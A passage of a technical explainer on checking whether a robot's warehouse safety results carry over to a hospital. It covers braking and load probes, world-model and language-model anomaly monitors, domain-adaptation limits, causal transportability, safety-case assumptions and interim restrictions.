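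4. The software computes μ = v²/(2gd) and compares the result with the grip recorded in the warehouse tests.

The robot should stop in 8.5 cm on the good floor, where μ is 0.6, and in 25.5 cm on the slippery one, where μ is 0.2. If the lidar can be wrong by 2 cm either way, the estimate of μ will fall between 0.49 and 0.78 on the good floor and between 0.19 and 0.22 on the slippery one. The estimate is imprecise for the good floor, but the ranges are far enough apart to distinguish the two floors.

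The robot has to brake hard for this test to work. With μ at 0.2, it can decelerate at up to about 2 m/s² (0.2 × 9.81) before it slides, so if it brakes gently, at 1 m/s², it stops in the same distance on both floors. A week of smooth deliveries is poor evidence about grip because the robot may never have braked hard enough to slide.

A braking test covers one strip of floor at one moment. It won't reveal a spill around the corner or polish applied an hour later. The formula does not include mass, because a heavier robot has more grip as well as more momentum. But a heavy load can still overpower the brakes or tip the robot over, so the hospital should repeat the test with the heaviest load it plans to carry.

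For loads, the equivalent probe is a trial lift. The robot raises a box 2 cm, holds it for a second and reads the force at its wrist. The warehouse tests used boxes of 2 to 15 kg, so a reading above 147 N (15 × 9.81) means the box is heavier than any the testers tried. Tilting the box a few degrees would also show whether the weight shifts, as it does with a half-full container of liquid. The lift can't show whether the contents are fragile, or whether a weak handle will hold all the way to the ward.

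### Comparing predicted with measured motion

Between probes, a monitor can compare each movement with what a model predicted. Engineers call the difference a residual. For speed, a simple version is

r = |v_measured − v_predicted| / σ

where σ is the typical size of the prediction error in the reference runs. Suppose the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s². After 0.3 seconds the model predicts 0.6 m/s, but on the slippery floor the robot is still doing 0.91 m/s. If σ is 0.05 m/s, the residual is about 6, which is more than enough for an alarm. However, the robot is already sliding by then, so the alarm is mainly useful for the next stop.

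A short formula can't predict the motion of a crane or a walking robot well enough, so researchers often train a world model, a network that predicts the next sensor readings from recent readings and the chosen action. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) reports that the prediction error of one such model, DreamerV3, rose when parts of a simulation changed abruptly. In the walking task, the error rose with each fall, which would help someone reading the log afterwards but is late for a warning.

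Better evidence comes from a real robotic crane. In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) recorded 240 runs by five drivers. In 40 runs something struck the load or its cable, and in 120 the researchers slowed one of the three motors to 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of its normal speed. The other 80 runs were normal.

The AWARE monitor computes two scores from a crane's motion. One network estimates hidden properties of the crane, such as motor strength, from the last 3.2 seconds of motion, and the first score measures how far this estimate is from its usual value. A world model then predicts how the crane would move if those properties were still normal, and the second score is the prediction error. The first score was better at detecting moderate motor faults, which resembled the variations in the training simulations, but the second was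 much better at detecting collisions, which the simulations had not included.

The team ran the comparison twice, once with accurate motion-capture data and once with noisier estimates from ordinary cameras. Average precision summarises how many alarms are correct as a monitor detects more of the faults, and 1 is perfect:

| Monitor | Motion capture | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|
| Random signal | 0.17 | 0.17 |
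| Mahalanobis distance on the raw readings | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Embeddings from a small language model | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| World-model prediction error alone | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| AWARE, both scores | 0.93 | 0.77 |

Prediction error worked well with clean data but was half as useful with noisy data, because noise looks like a prediction error. Noise affected the estimate of hidden properties less. The estimate also identified the faulty motor in 88% of cases from camera data alone, but it took about four seconds to settle, and the hospital robot could travel 6 metres in that time.

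Beddow and colleagues left out runs in which something blocked a camera, so these results don't show how AWARE handles a failing sensor. They also warn that a harmless new operating point, such as different terrain under a mobile robot, may set off false alarms. In the hospital, a thick carpet could cause a false alarm because it changes how the robot rolls, even though it may make stopping easier.

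### Which motion counts as normal

AWARE detects changes partly because its world model still predicts from the old dynamics. *ε-WM* (2026) instead uses prediction error to adapt a world model to the new dynamics. In one of its examples, a robot arm picks up a payload of about 1.4 kg eight steps before the prediction begins, and in another, an arm loses its payload. This adaptation helps control, but it reduces the error while the robot is still carrying the extra weight. A robot with an adaptive model should therefore also log how far the model's settings have moved from those used in the safety tests.

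Engineers face the same choice when they set alarm thresholds. In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) monitored a humanoid robot 50 times a second using only its body sensors. They trained a network on normal motion in simulation and raised an alarm when its predictions fitted any one reading, or all readings on average, much worse than during calibration. Thresholds set from simulated runs expose every mismatch between the simulator and the real robot, while those set from a short real run allow for the constant mismatches, including differences in ground contact, and reveal only later changes.

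The hospital should therefore keep the warehouse calibration, or the monitor will treat sliding on the polished floor as normal.

Munn and colleagues used three one-minute calibration runs on the real robot. With an added check on the range of each reading, RAPT caught 56 of 63 runs with a fault, such as a changed payload, delayed signals, a failed motor or a push. It raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs. An older type of learned detector caught 18 of the faulty runs and raised two false alarms. With so few normal runs, RAPT's true false alarm rate could be as high as about 28%, at 95% confidence.

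A hospital could also compare whole shifts instead of single moments. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (Dao and Fern, 2026) compares the distribution of joint readings and actions on a real robot with the distribution in simulation, without aligning the two recordings in time. It uses the difference to correct the simulator, and less than five minutes of data from the real robot was enough to reduce drift substantially. The same comparison between warehouse and hospital logs could show that the robot now moves differently, but not why. Different routes or loads would also change the readings.

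A small residual doesn't prove safety either, because the predictor can be wrong. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a learned dynamics model predicted stable walking for a policy that failed catastrophically in the reference simulator. Engineers who used such a model to predict the robot's behaviour on a new floor could be falsely reassured.

### Force at the point of contact

A robot that wipes a table or plugs in a cable can look normal on camera while it presses too lightly or jams. Qiao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *MAIA*, using a robot arm with a force sensor at its wrist. They recorded 2,852 runs of 18 tasks, such as inserting plugs, pressing switches and wiping bowls, and labelled every video frame as normal or anomalous. Their world model uses recent images, recent forces and the planned actions to predict the images and forces for the next 50 steps (1.7 seconds).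 A second network then estimates whether something will go wrong in that time.

These are the balanced accuracies, where guessing scores 0.5. The full version had 10 training runs for each new task:

| Version | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| Images and planned actions | 0.665 | 0.648 |
| Images, planned actions and force | 0.765 | 0.710 |

The planned actions didn't help on average until the team added force, probably because a plan contains the intended motion but not the resistance the arm will meet. Force helped most in wiping, where a cloth can lose contact with the surface and still appear to follow the right path. Two novelty scores that the team fitted to normal runs of each new task achieved only 0.504 and 0.508 on wiping, which is close to chance.

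On familiar tasks, the monitor gave a sustained warning before only 46% of the anomalies, with a median lead of just under a second. A wrist sensor also detects only what the arm touches, so its reading may not change if the side of the robot's base pushes a patient's walking frame.

### Who is nearby

The danger can also grow when the floor, the load and the robot's behaviour all stay the same. Car makers rate a hazard by its severity, by exposure (how often the situation arises) and by controllability (how easily the people involved can avoid harm). Moving a robot from a workplace with warehouse staff to one with patients can make all three worse.

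In a hypothetical example, someone comes within a metre of the robot twice an hour in the warehouse and 20 times an hour in the hospital. The chance of a bump is 1 in 1,000 per close pass in both places. A warehouse worker is injured in 1 in 50 bumps, and a frail patient in 1 in 5.

| | Close passes per hour | Hours per contact | Hours per injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 2 | 500 | 25,000 |
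| Hospital | 20 | 50 | 250 |

Injuries become 100 times as frequent without any change in the policy. The increase could be even larger, because this figure assumes the same chance of contact, and patients may not step aside.

The hospital can test exposure by keeping an encounter log. For each close pass, the robot records the smallest distance, its speed, and whether the person was a child, walked unaided, or used a frame or wheelchair. The makers compare this log with the warehouse record. If the 300 warehouse runs took ten minutes each, they included only about 100 close passes, and the hospital robot would exceed that number in five hours. If there were no collisions in 100 passes, the makers can claim with 95% confidence only that the chance of a collision is below about 3% per pass.

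The log relies on the robot's own person detector, so it will undercount the people the detector misses. A separate ceiling sensor or a nurse with a tally sheet should check the counts for a few hours. Cameras also can't show whether a visitor has encountered the robot before, or whether a patient is deaf or confused. The ward staff know more about that, and a change in visiting hours may be better evidence than any image.

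In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando proposes widening the operational design domain into a "site envelope", which includes human density, staff workflows and permissions as well as space and lighting. In one of Ando's examples, a hospital robot is still on its map but outside its envelope because privacy rules prevent data collection. Such rules also apply to the encounter log, so the hospital might have to store only distances and categories, without images. The article reports no experiments.

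To test severity and controllability, the makers can use padded dummies, including one at child height and one behind a walking frame, and measure the robot's clearance and contact force at low speed. Dummies can't show how a frightened person reacts, and a child who chases the robot for fun will do things the test engineers didn't plan for.

### What the objects mean

A bottle of water and a bottle of corrosive cleaner can look alike, and they may weigh the same in a trial lift. The most reliable check is to scan the label and look it up in the hospital's stock list, treating any bottle with a missing or unreadable label as hazardous until a person decides whether it is. This check will fail if someone has refilled the bottle with something else.

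Other hazards, called semantic anomalies, are visible but depend on how ordinary things are combined. For example, an automated car may obey a traffic light that is being carried on a truck. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues looked for such anomalies in a driving simulator. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of phrases, and a language model went through the list and classified the scene as normal or anomalous. The 50 anomalies included trucks carrying traffic lights, stop signs printed on billboards, and an elephant on the road.

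*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced AESOP, a system that first compares an embedding of the scene with past experience, which takes a fraction of a second. AESOP uses a large language model only if the scene is unusual, to assess whether it is hazardous enough for a fallback. The paper also tested embeddings taken directly from camera images with the image encoder CLIP. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) tested a similar fast detector for ships on a small set of images with hazards edited into them.

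| Test | Anomalies or hazards detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Elhafsi and colleagues, descriptions from the object detector | 92% | 22% |
| Elhafsi and colleagues, correct descriptions from the simulator | 100% | 8% |
| AESOP, GPT-4 judging which oddities in written flight scenarios are hazardous | 89% | 10% |
| AESOP, CLIP on driving images, with familiar routes | 86% | 5% |
| AESOP, CLIP on driving images, with routes missing from the reference set | 99% | 57% |
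| *Foundation models on the bridge*, edited ship images | 100% | about 4% |

The detection rates are impressive, especially since two ordinary novelty detectors found only 30% and 48% of the anomalies in the 2023 test. But Elhafsi and colleagues counted an anomaly as detected if any image of it raised an alarm, and they counted false alarms per image. At two images a second, a 22% false alarm rate means one false alarm about every 2.3 seconds. Even with perfect descriptions, there would be one about every six seconds.

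The two CLIP rows matter most for a robot that has moved to a new environment. When the reference set left out the routes where the anomalies appeared, CLIP flagged more than half of the ordinary scenes, because its embeddings mix what a scene means with how it looks. Hospital scenes would likewise be missing from the reference set of a robot evaluated elsewhere. In the paper's tests, describing the scene in words first avoided the problem, but this depends on the description being accurate.

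Elhafsi and colleagues also tested their monitor on a simulated robot arm that put blocks into bowls while a distracting object sat on the table. The monitor flagged 86% of the objects that resembled a block or bowl and only 16% of those that didn't, much as a person would. Yet across both kinds of object, it flagged 52% of the failed runs and 50% of the successful ones, so its alarms were almost no help in predicting whether the policy would fail. The policy often failed in ways that had no obvious connection to the distracting object, such as reaching for an empty part of the table.

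A language model also cannot correct a description that is wrong to begin with. If the robot's detector labels a bottle of cleaner as "water bottle", the language model will treat the contents as water, however sound its reasoning. In the driving test, it caught only 9% of the object detector's mistakes, while one of the novelty detectors caught 80% at a similar false-alarm rate.

Speed is another obstacle. GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average to answer from the drone's computer, and the hospital robot would cover 28 metres in that time. AESOP's planner therefore keeps escape routes open while it waits, usually by slowing the robot down. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) does the slow reasoning before the run. Large models list possible dangers, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature", and during the run the robot only has to measure how close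 each description of its surroundings is to the items on the list. This is fast enough for a moving robot, but the robot can miss a danger that isn't on the list.

Newer language models than these would probably reason better, but the results from 2026 show that they also need the right kind of data. Beddow and colleagues gave a vision-language monitor images from the crane's collision runs and told it which anomaly to look for, but its average precision was only 0.37. Munn and colleagues gave a language model a more suitable job, diagnosing the cause of an alarm. After an alarm, they gave it RAPT's body-sensor data and one image, and it chose the right cause from 21 categories in 12 of 16 cases. An engineer can check such a diagnosis before acting on it, and safety does not depend on getting it within a second.

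### New requests in a familiar room

The hospital may give the robot new tasks in a corridor where it has worked for months. The first check compares each request with a record of tested tasks. Before the robot moves, its software breaks the request into an action, an object, a destination and a recipient, and looks up that combination. "Put the box on the shelf" is in the record, but "hand the cup to the patient in bed 12" has a new action, object and recipient, so the software refers the request to a person.

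Matching whole sentences by similarity would be less reliable. "Put the tray on the box" and "put the box on the tray" contain the same words, and a text embedding may place them close together. Looking up each part of the request avoids this problem, but it does not detect when a familiar request changes meaning. If the ward begins to keep medicines on a shelf that used to hold towels, "clear the shelf" is still on the list, even though it now means moving medicines. Ando makes a similar point about hospital workflows. The only remedy is for staff to report such changes.

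A second check is whether the policy responds to the wording at all. In the tests by Fei and colleagues, policies often continued the original task after the instruction changed. Engineers can test for this without moving the robot by giving the policy one stored image with two instructions, such as "take the red box" and "take the blue box", and comparing the planned movements. If the plans are nearly the same, the policy is ignoring the words, but even if they differ, it may have chosen the wrong box both times.

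### Hardware, software and timing

Changes to the robot itself are the easiest to test for, because the makers know what the answer should be. The robot could run most of these checks at its charging dock every morning:

| What may have changed | Check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera mount | Compare the position of a printed marker in the image with its recorded position | A knock later in the day |
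| Gripper | Close it on a reference block, and measure the width and force | Worn pads that hold a dry block but not a wet glass |
| Coordinate frame of the arm | Command a 5 cm move in each direction and measure it with a fixed camera | Errors that appear only at full reach |
| Delay | Measure the time from image capture to motor command | Delay inside the camera, before it stamps the time |
| Software version | Compare digital fingerprints of the policy, settings, map and drivers with those in the test record | An overheated processor that runs the right files slowly |

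Small errors can matter, since a camera that has tilted by 1° misplaces an object 3 metres away by about 5 cm. The 5 cm test move would have revealed the rotated frame that caused most of the policies Hwang and colleagues tested to fail. Munn and colleagues report that RAPT flagged errors of this kind while they were setting up their robot, including wrist motors with badly tuned control settings. A motion monitor can therefore catch problems that nobody put on the checklist.

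Delay deserves as much attention as grip. At 1.5 m/s, an extra quarter of a second before the brakes engage adds about 0.38 m to the stopping distance, as much as a fall in the coefficient of friction from 0.6 to 0.2. The average delay can hide occasional long ones. If the robot makes ten decisions a second and 1% are late, one is late about every ten seconds. Ando recommends reporting the 99th percentile, the delay that only 1% of decisions exceed. The hospital should measure it on a busy afternoon, when the wireless network is slowest.

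A fingerprint shows that the software has changed, but not whether the change matters. Ando suggests repeating tests after any update to the model, prompt, map, skills or safety monitor. An easy first step is to replay recorded observations from the warehouse runs through the new version and compare its actions with the old ones, using the same random noise for both. Engineers can then investigate any large differences. Small differences are only weak evidence that the change is harmless, because in a replay the robot's actions don't affect what it sees next. In a real corridor, a steering difference of half a degree per decision can add up until the robot is heading for the wall.

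## Deciding whether the earlier safety result carries over

Once the hospital has tested its light, floors and loads, it has to decide how far the safety result from the 300 warehouse runs still applies. This is easiest when the hospital has the same conditions as the warehouse, only in different proportions.

### The same conditions in a different mix

Suppose a robot fails in 0.1% of its runs in bright light and 2% of its runs in dim light. If 95% of runs are in bright light and 5% in dim light, its overall failure rate is

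0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%

In a building where 60% of runs are in bright light and 40% in dim light, the rate is

0.60 × 0.1% + 0.40 × 2% = 0.86%

The robot now fails more than four times as often, although it is no worse in either kind of light. This calculation is an example of reweighting. If z stands for a condition and an asterisk marks the new building, the general formula is

P*(failure) = Σ P(failure | z) P*(z)

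where the sum covers every condition z. The failure rates come from the old tests and the new proportions come from a light meter, so the hospital doesn't have to wait for failures to happen.

Reweighting can put most of the weight on the weakest evidence. The hypothetical robot completed 10 runs in dim light without a collision, but so few runs can't rule out a collision rate of 26% in dim light. If 40% of the hospital's runs are in dim light, the highest overall collision rate the tests can't rule out is about 10% (0.4 × 26%).

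The formula also depends on two assumptions, and neither holds in the hospital. One is that the testers tried every condition that occurs in the new building. Nobody tested the robot between 40 and 300 lux, so there is no failure rate to put into the sum for a corridor at 160 lux. Suppose half of the hospital's runs are bright, 20% are dim and 30% are in untested light. The tested part contributes 0.45% (0.5 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2%), and the untested part could contribute anything from 0 to 30%. The makers might reasonably guess that the rate at 160 lux lies between the bright and dim rates, but they can't make a similar guess for floors, because they tested only one kind.

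The other assumption is that the failure rate within each condition stays the same. The 2% failure rate in dim light was measured in warehouse aisles with dry concrete and trained staff. There is no reason to expect the same rate in a dim hospital ward, which may have a polished floor and a patient using a walking frame.

Broad conditions hide differences, so the makers could define narrower ones that separate "dim, polished, patient with a frame" from "dim, concrete, staff". That makes the second assumption more plausible, but the first no longer holds because the new condition has no test runs. More careful counting can't solve this, so the makers need to know something about why the robot fails.

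### What sensor data cannot reveal

It would be convenient if the hospital could skip all this and measure how similar its sensor data are to the warehouse's. A well-known result in machine learning shows how far that can go. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied models that answer a yes-or-no question, such as "can the robot safely drive at full speed here?" They proved an upper limit on a model's error rate in a new setting. Leaving out a term for the limited number of samples, it is

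new error ≤ old error + ½d + λ

Here the divergence d measures how different the inputs from the two settings are. Engineers can estimate it from unlabelled data, meaning recordings without the right answers. They mix images from both buildings and train a classifier to predict which building each image came from. If the best possible classifier has an average error rate of e, then ½d = 1 − 2e. When it does no better than chance, e is 50% and the divergence is zero. The classifier must come from a family chosen so that d reflects only differences that could make two candidate models disagree.

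The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old-setting and new-setting error that any single candidate model could achieve. Suppose that 5% of images in each building show a shiny floor that looks the same in both, but gives good grip in the warehouse and poor grip in the hospital. The right answer for those images is "yes" in one building and "no" in the other, so whatever a model answers, it will be wrong in one of them. Any model's two error rates therefore add up to at least 5%, so λ is at least 5%.

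The limit's numerical value is nearly useless for the hospital. A classifier could probably tell wards from warehouse aisles with an error rate of 1%, which makes ½d equal to 0.98, so the limit allows almost any failure rate. The omitted sampling term is even larger. For a family of models with a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) of 1,000 and 100,000 images from each building, it is about 2, although an error rate can't exceed 1. The result is still useful because it separates d, which engineers can estimate from sensor data, from λ, which they can't. Estimating λ requires the right answers in the new setting, and unlabelled data don't contain them.

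Could a cleverer method work around this? Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that none can without further assumptions. A simple version of their argument puts the inputs on a line:

1. The old inputs lie at the odd-numbered positions, and the right answer for all of them is "no".
2. The new inputs lie at the even-numbered positions, without answers. The positions are so close together that the two sets of inputs are almost impossible to tell apart by the divergence.
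3. In one possible world the right answer for all the new inputs is "no", and in another it is "yes".
4. A learning method receives exactly the same data in both worlds. Whatever model it produces, the model's error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

For the same reason, a similarity score cannot by itself show that the warehouse result carries over, however good the encoder is. Cameras in two hospitals could record the same images even if one hospital's floor polish preserves grip and the other's ruins it. The score compares those images with the warehouse recordings, so it would be the same for both hospitals. Engineers who treat a high score as proof would be right about the first hospital and wrong about the second.

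Reweighting can fail in the same way. The impossibility paper describes two tasks with identical available data, where a method can reweight its training examples to match the new inputs. Reweighting cuts the error from 100% to nearly zero in one task but raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other. The error rises in the second task because the right answers changed along with the setting, which breaks the assumption that the rate within each condition stays the same.

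These proofs cover the worst case, which real buildings rarely match. Predictions as good as those by Majumdar and colleagues can help a hospital decide what to test first. But even their smaller average error, 10 percentage points, is more than ten times a collision rate of 0.86%.

### Working out what to measure again

To do better, engineers need test results from the new building or a good reason to believe that some of the causes of failure work the same way there. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a method for the second option, originally for experiments on people. A result is transportable if researchers can work out what it would be in a new population from the old experiment plus observations of the new population. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, decide this with a selection diagram, which takes three steps:

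1. Draw an arrow from each cause to its effect, ending at the outcome of interest.
2. Add a marker to every quantity whose value might come about differently in the new place. A missing marker is an assumption that nothing about that step has changed.
3. Look for a set of measured quantities that "screens off" the markers. This means that once we know their values, knowing which place we are in gives no further information about the outcome.

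Their first example is a treatment tested in Los Angeles and intended for New York, where people are older. If age is the only difference that matters, researchers can reweight the effect in each age group by New York's ages. In symbols,

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

where y is the outcome, z is age, and do(x) means that the experimenters set x themselves. For the robot, x is the installed policy, y is a collision and z might be the light level. This is the reweighting formula again, but the diagram shows when it is legitimate.

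In the second example, the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages, and skill matters only because it tends to go with age. If skills differ between the cities only because New Yorkers learn earlier, the result carries over unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the result may need some adjustment. The available data can look identical in both cases, so the researchers have to decide based on what they know about the causes.

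A robot's makers could easily make this mistake with the time of day. Suppose they recorded the hour of each run but not the light level, and the robot failed more often at night because the aisles were dim. If the hospital's basement lamps stay on all night, giving extra weight to the night runs will overstate the risk there. Weighting runs by hour will also understate the risk in a ward that closes its blinds at noon.

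For the hospital robot, a simplified diagram might contain these quantities:

| Quantity | Direct causes | Marked as different? | What the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light at the camera | Lamps, windows, time of day | Yes | A week of light readings |
| Grip | Floor material, polish, spills | Yes | Braking tests |
| Distance at which the robot detects a person | Light, cameras, policy, the person's appearance | Yes, for people with frames or wheelchairs | Detection tests with dummies |
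| Stopping distance | Speed, grip, brake delay | No | A calculation |
| Collision | Detection distance, stopping distance, the person's movements | Yes, since patients may not step aside | Staged encounters |
| Injury | Collision speed, load, the person's frailty | Yes | Force measurements and a stricter limit |

Stopping distance has no marker, even though the robot needs more room to stop in the hospital, because grip has changed but the physical rule that connects grip, speed and stopping distance has not. The makers can therefore measure grip alone and calculate stopping distance, without repeating every test on every floor.

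The makers can estimate the collision rate for a combination of conditions they never tested, such as dim light on a polished floor, by comparing measured detection distances with calculated stopping distances. Suppose they drive the robot towards a stationary dummy 200 times in a dim aisle, and record how far away the dummy is when the robot detects it. At 1.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds before the brakes engage, the robot needs 0.49 m to stop on concrete (μ = 0.6) and 0.87 m on a polished floor (μ = 0.2). If the robot detected the dummy at less than 0.49 m in 4 runs and at less than 0.87 m in 18 runs, the estimated collision rate is 2% on concrete and 9% on the polished floor.

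That calculation assumes that the floor doesn't affect how soon the robot detects a person, which is why the diagram has no arrow from one to the other. But a polished floor reflects lamps, which may interfere with the cameras. The hospital can check this easily by repeating some of the detection tests on the polished floor at a very low speed. The calculation also applies only to a person who stands still, so it doesn't replace the staged encounters.

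Some differences need no adjustment. If the hospital only uses the robot more often, the risk per run stays the same, although injuries per month rise. Pearl and Bareinboim prove the equivalent for medicine, that a difference in how many people choose a treatment doesn't affect how well it works. If every quantity has a marker, however, nothing from the warehouse carries over and the hospital has to evaluate the robot from scratch.

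Results from several sites can help too. The warehouse has dim aisles but no polished floors, and a factory that uses the same robot might have the reverse. Pearl and Bareinboim report later work showing that researchers can sometimes combine several studies to answer a question that none could answer alone. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) extends selection diagrams to agents that use data from earlier environments to learn which action to choose in a new one.

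Causal models are still fairly new in robotics, and *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios* (2026) describes their adoption as uneven. In *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?*, Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues (2026) transferred a causal model to a real service robot that patrols corridors. They used it to predict how competently the robot would navigate and to intervene when predicted competence was low. This helped in complex situations but made little difference in simple ones. *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) takes a causal structure learned in simulation, assumes it still holds around real people, and re-estimates only its parameters, which takes about two minutes. It leaves extensive tests across different sites to future work. Both projects aim to improve navigation, and neither shows that a collision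 rate measured in one building holds in another.

### Turning assumptions into a decision

These assumptions belong in the safety case, which already contains the argument that the robot is safe enough. Whoever writes it should start from the harm and work backwards to the evidence they need. Loba and colleagues warn that teams who gather evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have. They link this bias to severe accidents, including in aviation. For example, the makers of the warehouse robot would be tempted to build their safety case around its 300 clean runs.

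The list of assumptions has to include every unmarked quantity in the diagram and the claim that the robot is the same machine. According to *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026), a VLA with identical weights can still be a different policy if someone changes the settings that convert its outputs into physical movements. The paper proposes checking this interface before the robot moves, but notes that this check doesn't cover perception, dynamics or the quality of the policy itself. The list therefore has to include the conversion settings as well as the checkpoint.

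The hospital then matches each assumption to one of the tests it already has, and records one of three results. Here is part of such a list:

| Assumption | Check | Basement | Polished staff corridor | Ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same policy and conversion settings | Digital fingerprints | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Grip of at least 0.5 | Braking test | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Light within the tested bands | Light meter | Holds | Holds | Fails |
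| Everyone nearby knows the robot | Encounter log and staff reports | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Floor reflections don't delay detection | Slow detection test | Holds | Unknown | Unknown |
| Tasks match the tested ones | Request lookup | Holds | Holds | Fails |

As in the rule-based monitor, "unknown" has to count as a failure until someone runs the check. Ando similarly proposes requiring research papers to state what they did not measure.

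There are four possible decisions:

- The result is still valid if every assumption holds and the mix of conditions is close to the tested one. It is also valid for any mix if even the worst tested condition meets the safety target.
- It is valid after reweighting if only the mix has changed, and the recalculated rate meets the target with enough confidence.
- The hospital needs a partial retest if an assumption fails or is unknown, and the diagram shows which measurements it affects.
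- It needs a full retest if the changes affect most of the diagram, or if nobody can say what they affect.

The hospital can decide separately for each area and shift. The warehouse result is still valid in the basement on day shifts, where the floor is concrete and the staff have had the same training. For the basement at night, the result could be reweighted, but 10 dim runs leave the failure rate too uncertain, so more are needed. The polished staff corridor needs a partial retest of stopping and detection. On the wards, the floor, light, people and tasks have all changed, so only a full retest is defensible. The number of runs each retest needs depends on the failure rate the hospital will accept.

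Averaging the results would be a mistake. Four of the six assumptions hold in the polished corridor, but a robot that can't stop in time is dangerous no matter how well its software versions match. Ando therefore treats safety, security, governance, updates and awareness of the site's limits as gates. Failing any one of them caps or blocks the robot's readiness score, even if the robot is excellent at its task. Ando concedes that nobody has validated this scheme at scale and that it has no universal thresholds, so the hospital would have to set its own. It should do so before it sees the results, when it is less tempted to pick thresholds that give the cheapest outcome.

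### Keeping the safety case up to date

A correct decision can become wrong within a few months if the hospital changes its floor polish or moves a ward. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, addresses this with safety performance indicators, such as how often the automated trucks fail to detect snowfall.

The reweighting example provides a simple indicator. If d is now the share of runs in dim light, the failure rate in percent is

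0.1(1 − d) + 2d = 0.1 + 1.9d

Suppose the hospital's target is a failure rate of at most 1%. The robot meets it as long as d stays at or below about 47%, so the hospital can track the share of dim runs and act if it passes that level. The hospital would notice a problem much sooner this way than by counting rare failures. Other assumptions need their own indicators, such as the lowest grip in this week's braking tests or the number of close passes per hour.

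Loba and colleagues note that several indicators may cross their thresholds soon after launch, and that the remedy may be to correct a threshold or the assumptions behind it without changing the structure of the argument. This is easier than restructuring the argument, but it can hide a real problem. If the share of dim runs reaches 55%, the hospital could remove the warning by raising the limit to 60%, but only new evidence about the failure rate would justify that. For example, if many more tests showed that the robot fails in 1% of dim runs instead of 2%, it would meet the target even in a building that was always dim, and the limit would be unnecessary.

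An indicator also shows which claim is in doubt, but not how much more dangerous the robot has become. In the Bayesian network by Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, the recalculated confidence also depends on whether the data were appropriate and the testing adequate. However, the network can only update the connections its designers put in, so it wouldn't respond to a new floor polish unless it had a variable for grip.

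Researchers call a safety case that changes along with the system a dynamic safety case. Leahy and colleagues suggest that an autonomous system might one day rerun simulations or tests and update its own verification, although someone would then have to verify the component that does this. Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, apply the idea to collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, and report that practical applications are still scarce. For now, a hospital would benefit from having a named engineer review the list every month and after every reported change.

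### Assumptions that nobody listed

This procedure is limited because the list will never be complete. Leahy and colleagues point out that engineers can't model aspects of an environment they don't know about, so they have to rely on their expectations of what could happen. The warehouse team might never think of the alcohol gel that drips from hand dispensers onto a hospital floor. If "no gel on the floor" isn't on the list, the robot can pass every check and still slide into someone.

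This is a serious objection, but leaving the assumptions unwritten doesn't remove them. A hospital that runs the robot on its wards because of the warehouse tests is already assuming that gel doesn't matter. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because explicit assumptions attract criticism. That criticism is useful in a safety case. A nurse who knows about the gel can correct the assumption that "the floor is as grippy as concrete", but only if someone has shown it to her.

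The hospital can also monitor quantities that many causes affect. Gel, polish, water and worn wheels all lengthen the stopping distance, so measuring it at every hard stop can catch these causes even if nobody has listed them. A quantity closer to the harm covers more unlisted causes but gives a later warning, and a near miss is about as late as the hospital can accept. Any single quantity will also miss some causes. Measuring stopping distance, for example, won't catch a patient tripping over a parked robot.

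Novelty scores can also help here, despite their limits. A sudden rise may draw attention to a visible change that isn't on the list, such as a row of new dispensers. An engineer can then work out whether the change matters, which the score alone can't show. Leahy and colleagues note that neither out-of-distribution detection nor runtime monitoring is designed to show that a system's model of its environment has stopped being accurate.

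The hospital can roughly estimate how incomplete the list is by recording, after every near miss or unexplained stop, whether the cause was already listed. If 3 of the first 10 causes are new, the list is clearly poor. If none of the next 50 is new, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 6% of such events have unlisted causes, provided that future events resemble those 50. A rare and severe cause could still be missing, and a move to another ward would require a new count.

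## Restricting use and retesting in the new environment

A partial or full retest of the hospital's robot may take weeks. Until it is finished, somebody has to decide what the robot may still do. The options range from lowering its top speed to taking it out of service.

### Limits until the retest is done

A speed limit is the mildest restriction, and engineers can calculate it if they know what has changed. The robot stops within 0.49 m from 1.05 m/s on the polished floor, the same distance it needed from 1.5 m/s on concrete in the warehouse tests, so a limit of 1 m/s keeps its stopping distance within that figure. The limit doesn't protect a patient whom the robot fails to detect.

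The hospital can also limit the robot's tasks and where it can go, for instance by keeping it in the basement on day shifts, where the warehouse result is still valid. The hospital should build this limit into the robot's map, because a notice on the lift door works only if everyone reads it.

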